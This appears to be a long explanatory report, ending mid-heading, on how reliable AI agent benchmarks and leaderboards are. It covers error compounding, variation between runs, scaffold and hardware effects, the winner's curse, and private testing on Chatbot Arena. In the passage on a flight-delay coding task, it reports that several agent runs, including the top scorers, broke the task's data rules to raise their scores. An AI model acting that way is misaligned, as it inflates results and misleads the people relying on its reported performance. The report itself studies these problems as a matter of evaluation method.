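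Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. In February 2026 Ord withdrew this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls during a task. Zhao proves that the pooled results are not enough to settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk never falls within any one task. The choice of curve matters most when a buyer needs high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit about equally well, and one gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times the other's.

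Some steps may hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that reliability depends on a few key decisions, not on every token (word or part of a word) that a language model writes. If only ten of the 100 steps could ruin a claim, the two candidates would succeed about 90% and 95% of the time. No single benchmark has yet measured the quantities in the paper's model together, as the paper acknowledges.

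### Errors that someone catches

The formula also treats every error as final. If the 99% system notices and immediately repairs 80% of its errors, it completes 82% of 100-step claims, while a 99.5% system that repairs nothing completes 61%. If both repair 80% of their errors, they complete 82% and 90%. The stronger system can still do tasks twice as long, but its lead at 100 steps shrinks from 24 points to about nine. A test that scores single steps would not measure the ability to repair errors.

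Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the task failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a model keep count of the records it had processed. After Serval changed one of the counts by ten, the error persisted in all 20 runs, but all 20 runs recovered within two steps when each later message included the correct count. A simple check in the scaffold may therefore help more than an extra half point of accuracy.

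Voting is another remedy. If the council's systems answer each step three times and take the majority, and the errors are independent, they complete 97% and 99% of 100-step claims. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of more than a million steps without a mistake, using votes on every step. But voting cannot fix an error that the model makes every time, and Sinha and colleagues found that it helped only marginally on their running totals. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the failure rates of separate agents for a similar reason. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so a second copy is a weaker check than the multiplication suggests.

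Human checking can turn a difference in success rates into a difference in the amount of work. Suppose that council staff inspect the work after every 20 steps, catch every error, and send faulty blocks back to be redone. Both systems then finish every claim, but the weaker one needs about 122 steps on average, a tenth more than the stronger one's 111. This depends on staff catching the errors and on the work being reversible, which it isn't if, for example, the system has already sent a letter to the landlord.

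### Error bars on 99% and 99.5%

The effect of compounding depends on the true gap between the systems, but the council has only a measured gap. Suppose it tests each system on 1,000 separate steps, and one makes ten errors and the other five. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the ends of the 95% confidence interval for each error rate, both for this test and for one ten times as long.

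| Errors in the test | Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 98.2–99.5% | 16–62% | 38–144 steps |
| 5 in 1,000 | 98.8–99.8% | 31–85% | 59–426 steps |
| 100 in 10,000 | 98.8–99.2% | 29–44% | 57–85 steps |
| 50 in 10,000 | 99.3–99.6% | 52–69% | 105–186 steps |

When each system is tested on 1,000 steps, the forecasts are too imprecise to be much use. If two equally good systems made 15 errors between them, the split would be ten to five or more uneven about three times in ten. If both really got 99.25% of steps right, each would complete 47% of the claims, but after a ten-to-five split the formula would forecast 37% for one and 61% for the other. That 24-point gap would come entirely from a chance difference of five errors. Because part of a measured lead is usually luck, a forecast should at least start from the shrunken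 gap.

Even these intervals are too narrow if errors come in clusters, because 1,000 steps from a few claims hold less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. In records of self-driving car tests, Pan and colleagues found that allowing for uneven failures increased the standard error on one company's trend by about 40%, so that an apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from no change.

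The council could instead use its 10,000 steps to run 100 complete claims per system. If the true success rates were 37% and 61%, each estimate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. These intervals would be only slightly wider than those from 10,000 separate steps, and the council wouldn't have to assume that the steps are independent or that errors are never repaired.

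## Repeated runs: how far scores move when the model stays the same

If the council put its 500 questions to system A again next week, A would probably not score exactly 81%. The more scores move like this, the stronger the winner's curse. Researchers have measured this movement by keeping the model fixed and changing something else, such as the run, the computer, the scaffold or the questions. These experiments measure how much luck affects a score, but finding out what happens when someone then picks the winner requires evidence from real leaderboards.

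### Running the same test again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model with two scaffolds and two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores among the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

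The distance between best and worst grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It lay between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good systems will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. If one system really is two points better, a single run of each will still put it behind about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each system an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap:

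| True gap | Lowest variation (0.7 points) | Median variation (1.5 points) | Highest variation (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest next word. In theory, every run should then be identical, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were the same, and then the model phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

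How much a total score varies depends on how many tasks are borderline. A task that the system solves with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, which is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails. With independent attempts, the standard deviation of the score on $N$ tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{N}}$$

*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows how common borderline tasks can be. Over five runs of one mid-range system, 15 of 32 tasks passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The formula also implies that a system that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation above about 1 point, however inconsistent its results are. The best system that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved under two thirds of the tasks, so their figures probably overstate the noise for stronger systems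 on the same benchmark.

On some other benchmarks the scores barely moved. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, reports five repeats for each of ten systems. The standard deviation averaged only 1.3 points on 28 tasks, because 82.5% of the system-task combinations had the same result every time. Even so, the paper warns against ranking systems that are one or two passes apart. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its agent on a smaller version of SWE-bench, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. The set of tasks it solved changed much more than the total did. The agent solved 18% of the tasks in an average run, but 33% of them at least once across the six runs.

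The largest variation comes from LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task independently had a 69% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, so the scores varied as if almost no task reliably passed or failed. The scorer contributes to this variation because it writes new marking criteria for each task in every run.

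A more consistent scorer can still add noise. On *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, two models' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points over three complete runs. When the judge model scored the same responses three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.8 points. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the judge may account for much of the variation between runs. Neither kind of noise changed the order of the models.

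### The computer behind the score

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) explains that its cluster stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, whereas the leaderboard's cluster allowed brief overruns. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits.

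Scores changed for different reasons as the limits rose. Tripling the strict limit cut the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1%. Scores moved by less than two points, within the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Going from triple the limit to no limit cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under strict limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while models that write the mathematics from scratch can finish.

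This is a systematic error, so more runs on the same cluster won't remove it. If the council tests A and B on the same machines, extra memory will probably raise both scores, and the gap will change only if one system makes more use of it. But if the council compares scores from the suppliers' own reports, and one supplier used bigger machines, the gap will include the whole effect. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. That threshold is a rule of thumb from one demanding benchmark. When the company gave agents five times the memory on SWE-bench, scores rose by only 1.54 points.

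The company that hosts a model also affects its score. When the research organisation Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting services, every model's score varied between services. Some services cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. Unlike in its normal evaluations, Epoch AI marked an answer wrong if errors persisted after three retries, so its results are what a careless evaluator might publish. It also reports that MiniMax, a model developer, measured a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own programming interface and a widely used standard one. By comparison, changing the prompt or temperature had little effect on simple questions. One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and temperatures, but reruns under the same settings varied by about as much because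 the benchmark has only 198 questions.

### One model in two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can move a score much further than rerunning the test. According to Epoch AI, it changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point change for GPT-4o on tau-bench, but this was a difference of four tasks out of 15, and rerunning the same setup could change the score by two tasks.

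A scaffold can also change the gap between two models. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a large coding model, and DeepSWE-preview, a smaller one. With their own simple scaffold and the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, both models scored between 34% and 35%. The averages of ten runs were precise enough to rule out luck as the reason the 32-point gap nearly disappeared.

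A smaller effect of the same kind could reverse the council's result. Suppose that A and B are models, and that each can run in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 74% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 79% | 78% | 78.5% |

A buyer who will use scaffold 1 should prefer A, which leads by two points. The same lead is misleading for a buyer who plans to build a new scaffold, because that buyer has more reason to prefer B.

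### Splitting the variation into signal and noise

Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this distinction precise. An analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, called the object of measurement, then lists the conditions that could reasonably have been different, called facets, such as the tasks or the scaffold. The analyst uses the data to estimate how much of the variation comes from each facet and each combination of facets, then sorts these amounts into signal and noise for the decision at hand. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, points out that repeating runs with one prompt and one model gives a result that generalises only to that prompt and that model.

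Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to agent leaderboards. Most of their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, and cover 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds at the tasks of nine benchmarks. They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They split the variation in success into these parts:

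- $V_M$: some models are better than others in every scaffold.
- $V_S$: some scaffolds are better than others with every model.
- $V_{MS}$: some models suit some scaffolds.
- $V_{TM}$ and $V_{TS}$: some models, and some scaffolds, do better on particular tasks.
- $V_E$: everything else, including run-to-run luck.

Some tasks are also harder than others for everyone, but that lowers all the scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged. For someone ranking bare models on $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds, only $V_M$ is signal. Measurement reliability is then

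$$r_{\text{model}} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MS}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{TM}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_E}{n_t n_s}}$$

For someone ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, the differences between scaffolds and the fit between model and scaffold are part of what they are buying, so both count as signal:

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{V_M + V_S + V_{MS}}{V_M + V_S + V_{MS} + \dfrac{V_{TM} + V_{TS} + V_E}{n_t}}$$

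Suppose that $V_M$, $V_{MS}$, $V_{TM}$ and $V_{TS}$ are all 1, $V_S$ is 0.5 and $V_E$ is 3.3, and that the test has 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Measurement reliability is then 0.96 for complete systems but only 0.64 for bare models. Increasing the number of tasks to 5,000 would raise the bare-model figure only to 0.67, because the term $V_{MS}/n_s$ does not depend on the number of tasks. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

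The real leaderboards follow the same pattern. Measurement reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for bare models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete systems | Bare models | Bare models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
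| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

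With unlimited extra tasks, the largest gain would be about 0.10, on tau-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, is the worst of these benchmarks at ranking models independently of their scaffolds, while CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45, is the best. A developer who has to choose a model before a scaffold would therefore gain little from a longer version of most of these benchmarks, and more from trying the same models in more scaffolds.

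The figures for bare models are rough. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one that specialists had built for that benchmark, which may be a bigger contrast than most buyers face. On USACO, only one model had results in both scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Complete systems and bare models also differ partly because of the definitions, since the same variation counts as signal in one formula and as noise in the other.

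#### One long benchmark or several short ones

For buyers who want a model that is good at many kinds of work, a model's special strength on one benchmark is also noise, and adding more tasks from that benchmark won't average it out. Hardy and colleagues project that a fixed number of tasks would rank bare models with a reliability of about 0.44 if the tasks all came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if they came from all nine.

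Spreading the tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each costs $8,144 and still has a projected reliability of 0.71. To check their method, Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of the models' general ability with the rankings on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores, though each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models and the advantage could be due to chance.

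This would not help the council. It wants answers about housing benefit, and averaging in scores for programming and flight bookings would hide the special strength it is looking for.

#### Rankings and pass marks

A test has to be more reliable for a pass mark than for a ranking, because a hard set of questions may push a good system below 80%. Task difficulty therefore counts as noise for a pass mark. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same benchmark were also the largest source of variation in the leaderboard data, accounting for about a third of the total, while lasting differences between models accounted for only about 3%.

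Hardy and colleagues estimated that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of the scores was close to zero on several. They conclude that none of the nine is good enough for absolute scores. If a pass mark is set on a fixed, published set of tasks, no system fails because it happened to get harder tasks, but a pass then applies only to those tasks in that scaffold.

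### What this means for the buyer of a complete system

The council is buying complete assistants, so it doesn't matter whether A's lead comes from the model or the scaffold. If the council gets the same scaffold that produced the score, it faces less ranking error than a department that picks a model and builds its own software around it. Many buyers benefit in the same way, which weakens the argument that benchmark rankings are mostly noise.

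High reliability also doesn't mean the test can separate A from B. The reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 are high partly because weak and strong systems appear on the same leaderboard. As a rough illustration, suppose the true scores on such a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points. At a reliability of 0.99, each measured score then has an error of about 1.5 points, as large as the median run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. Among finalists whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same test would have a reliability of only 0.3.

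High reliability for complete systems also depends on averaging over many tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program by how often it rated a late flight as likelier to be late than an on-time one. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs. When they compared agents on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that settling the order would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

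A buyer with one narrow job may not need to know which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, whichever agent produced it. But they had to check the attempts for rule-breaking before choosing. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had used data in forbidden ways. Excluding those ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but left the averages of the six combinations about as far apart as before. These results come from one task, so the numbers of runs needed will be different for other jobs.

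### The same questions or new ones

Rerunning a test can show precisely how a system does on the questions in it, but the council's residents will ask other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the two sides of NIST's distinction benchmark accuracy, for the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, for the wider set. The best single estimate is usually about the same for both, but the error bars differ because those for generalized accuracy also have to account for which questions happened to be included in the test.

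Keller and colleagues compared methods of calculating those error bars on results from 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The usual formula, which treats each question as a random draw, gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Another method, which fits one statistical model to all the results and estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability, gave the narrowest error bars for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. A better analysis can therefore support some gaps between models that the usual formula leaves in doubt, but under any method, a lead on new questions is less certain than a lead on the fixed ones.

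In the same analysis, a set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: answering questions about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. NIST reports that the models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but that the table questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty in the scores more on the logic task, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

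In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate once the researchers allowed for the choice of problems, including the pairs within the top three. More runs would not have helped much, because on average about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the error bars by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The researchers also point out that an evaluator who mistakenly treats 99 problems run five times as 495 separate results gets error bars about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

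These proportions can be applied to the council's two systems. Suppose that a quarter of the error variance in each score comes from run-to-run luck, which is typical of Zhou and colleagues' data, and that the errors of A and B correlate at 0.5 in a single run. The standard error of the gap between them is then:

| Runs of each system | Same 500 questions | New questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
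| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 points |

If A is still two points ahead after five runs each, the council can be almost certain that A is better on these 500 questions. It can be less sure that A would be better on new questions. For that comparison the lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With unlimited runs, the figure would still be about 11%. A five-point lead would be convincing evidence that A is better on new questions, even after a single run.

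The council would need about 1,600 questions run once, or 960 run five times, to reduce the error on new questions to 1 point. The larger set needs a third as many answers but requires writing and checking 640 more questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. For a council that pays specialists to write benefit questions, repeating each question a few times would probably be good value, provided the repeats aren't counted as new questions.

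## Audits of published leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank dozens of systems by scores that depend partly on luck, so their leaders should look better than they are, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues tested this on 14 benchmarks for which they had every system's result on every task. They estimate that the leader's score was 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high, and more than one point too high on seven of the benchmarks. Developers also choose which models to submit and which results to publish. The estimates don't cover the effect of those choices, and longer tests don't remove it.

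### Estimating the leader's luck

A leaderboard's raw data form a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry, which is usually a model in a particular scaffold. Xu and colleagues use a method called a bootstrap, drawing rows from this table at random, allowing repeats, to make an imitation leaderboard. The top entry on the imitation leaderboard usually scores higher on the drawn tasks than on the full set, because the random choice of tasks helped it win. The average of this excess over thousands of imitation leaderboards estimates how much luck raises the top entry's score.

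The draws have to be smaller than the real test. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one got lucky and leads by five tasks. If the draws are full-sized, the lucky entry's lead counts as real, so it wins too many of the imitation leaderboards and the method underestimates the luck. Smaller draws vary more, so entries that are nearly level swap places more often, as they would if they were truly equal. Xu and colleagues draw $m = N^{0.9}$ of the $N$ tasks, which is 268 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified, and then scale the result back to the full test:

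$$\text{correction} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average excess of the top entry}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that this removes most of the bias when a test has many tasks and the entries form groups of exact ties with clear gaps between them. They describe the grouping assumption as an idealisation, and real entries are rarely exactly tied.

The method also works for the council's two systems. If A and B again disagree on 80 of the 500 questions, A would come first in about 79% of draws of 268 questions, and the correction would be about 0.5 points, lowering A's score from 81% to 80.5%. The luck that raises the winner's score also lowers the loser's, so B's 79% becomes 79.5%, and the gap shrinks from two points to one.

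The draws also show how stable each entry's rank is. Xu and colleagues record each entry's rank in every draw and discard the best 10% and worst 10%, which leaves an 80% rank interval. They then go down the leaderboard from the top and put entries in the same tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. A and B would both have an interval from first to second, so they would share a tier.

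### What the 14 leaderboards show

The SWE-bench Verified data come from February 2026 and include 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, both using Claude 4.5 Opus in different scaffolds. The correction lowers their scores to 78.3%. It is 0.9 points, rather than the 1.1 for first place alone, because the tied entries share the corrections for first and second place.

The top three entries are nearly tied. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry, which solved two fewer tasks, came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries share the top tier.

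Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is a rough guide, because luck had also raised the previous record-holder's score. It may also be too lenient, since three entries at 76.8% are still in the top tier although they solved 12 fewer tasks than the leaders. There could still have been progress in 2025, because a series of small rises, each doubtful on its own, can add up to a large one.

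| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Estimated overstatement (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 | 5 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
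| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.6 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 1 |
| LiveBench, all three parts | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
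| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |

The two shortest tests have the largest overstatements, but the leader's margin also matters. The retail and telecom parts of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, have the same number of tasks and entries. The retail leader's score is too high by an estimated 2.2 points, and the telecom leader's by only 0.2, because the telecom leader is well ahead of the rest. The order can be uncertain even when the overstatement is small. On WildBench, the leader's score is almost exactly right on average, yet two entries share the top tier.

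Only two of the 14 leaderboards have a clear leader. One is LiveBench with its three parts combined, where one model came first in 99.0% of the draws, although two or more entries shared the top tier on each part separately. The other is Tau2-Bench telecom, where the leader came first in 94.3% of the draws. But when Xu and colleagues allowed for the possibility that scores on tasks about the same type of fault rise and fall together, that figure dropped to 75.5%, and the estimated overstatement rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. They treat this as a stress test because there are only three types of fault.

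### How good is the correction?

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the half used for ranking differed from its score on the other half by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. Both differences are larger than they would be for full-length tests, because halving a test raises the expected overstatement by about 40%.

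This is the most direct evidence that the winner's curse affects real leaderboards, but the correction worked less well on some sets of tasks than the averages suggest. On the airline tasks, the correction was 1.6 points too large. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, where each half had only 25 tasks, the leader's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6 of those points.

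They also simulated 100 leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified, so that they knew every entry's true score:

| Method | Average overstatement left in the winner's score | Typical error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Bootstrap with full-size draws | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Bootstrap with smaller draws | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
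| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

The smaller draws removed 85% of the average overstatement but only about a fifth of the typical error (root mean squared error). A corrected score is therefore right on average but is still likely to be wrong by a point or two in any particular case. Shrinkage did badly, probably because it estimated the spread of true scores from all 173 entries. Most of these are much weaker than the leaders, which widens the estimated spread and makes every score look reliable.

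The correction can overshoot when one entry really is far ahead. In a simulation with two models and 500 tasks, there was almost no winner's curse when the true gap was 10 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18 points. When the true gap was 0.5 points, the winner's score was 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time.

The estimated correction of 0.9 points for first place on SWE-bench Verified is more robust than the count of 13 entries in the top tier. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 software projects, and a system that understands one project may do well on all of its tasks. Allowing for this barely changed the correction but cut the top tier to four entries. Widening the rank intervals from 80% to 95% raised the count to 24. Smaller draws would have given larger corrections for first place, up to 1.9 points, so the published figure is at the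 low end. Entries in the same tier may still differ, because a tier only groups entries that the test can't put in order.

Xu and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point, and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point. Their estimates use the responses and judges' marks that each leaderboard had already released, and cover only chance variation in which tasks a benchmark contains. The correction doesn't account for models trained on the test, or for developers who submit many versions and publish the best.

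### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\pi$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

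On the usual Elo scale, a system with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, and a system with a 17-point lead wins about 52.4% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena data on two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their experience of submitting those models prompted the study.

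Researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the Arena to measure the benefit of a second try. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so this gap is not unusual. Even so, a company could gain four places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the Arena's voters probably preferred one version.

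Very small leads on such a leaderboard depend on very few votes. Suppose two models have been compared 3,000 times and one leads by one point. The leader has won only about nine more times than it has lost, and deleting nine of its wins would put the other model ahead. Chance alone typically moves the difference between wins and losses by about 55. The calculation is more complicated on the real Arena, where a model's score also depends on its results against every other opponent.

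#### Luck and strategy

Picking the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score through the winner's curse, but it can also bring a real gain, because voters may prefer the chosen variant. The table shows the size of both effects for a company that tests 27 variants, assuming independent errors and the same margins of error as in the experiment with identical copies.

| True spread of the variants (standard deviation) | Votes per variant | Best score above the variants' average | Part due to luck | Real part |
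|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical) | As in the experiment | 22 points | 22 points | 0 |
| None (identical) | Four times as many | 11 points | 11 points | 0 |
| 15 points | As in the experiment | 37 points | 13 points | 24 points |
| 15 points | Four times as many | 32 points | 4 points | 28 points |

Extra votes reduce the part of the company's lead that comes from luck, but they also help it find the variant that voters really prefer, so the real part of the lead grows. A rival that submits a single model of the same average quality would be about 30 points behind, no matter how many votes each model received.

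Whether this harms a buyer depends partly on how the site scores the variant after release. If it counts only new votes, the score is accurate because it no longer includes the luck that helped the variant get chosen. The buyer may even get a better model, since trying several versions and keeping the best is a normal part of product development. But the score is a poor guide to which company makes better models in general, and the chosen variant is the one that suits the Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues also point out that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could buy.

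The paper gives two figures for the gain in its simulations. Its summary reports about 100 points from 10 variants, while its detailed account reports about 50 points from 20. Under the formula for the expected maximum, the standard deviation among variants would have to be about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on the standard deviation assumed, so the experiments on the live site are better evidence.

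#### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the 100-point gain, arguing that the simulated numbers have nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't address the live experiments. The response also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gives 40.9% for open models. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that publish only their weights, for a total of 38.6%.

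The operators also said that their policy stops companies from reporting their highest score from testing, because the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted this statement, was disappointed by it because a company can look at all its private scores before deciding which model to release. The policy prevents a company from advertising a model that nobody can use, but it still allows the selection shown in the table above.

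According to the news site The Decoder, the operators deny that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage. They were reviewing some of the study's recommendations, including a fairer way to decide which models visitors see. Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish every private result and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. If every result were public, readers could at least see how many attempts a high score took.

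#### Practice on the test's own questions

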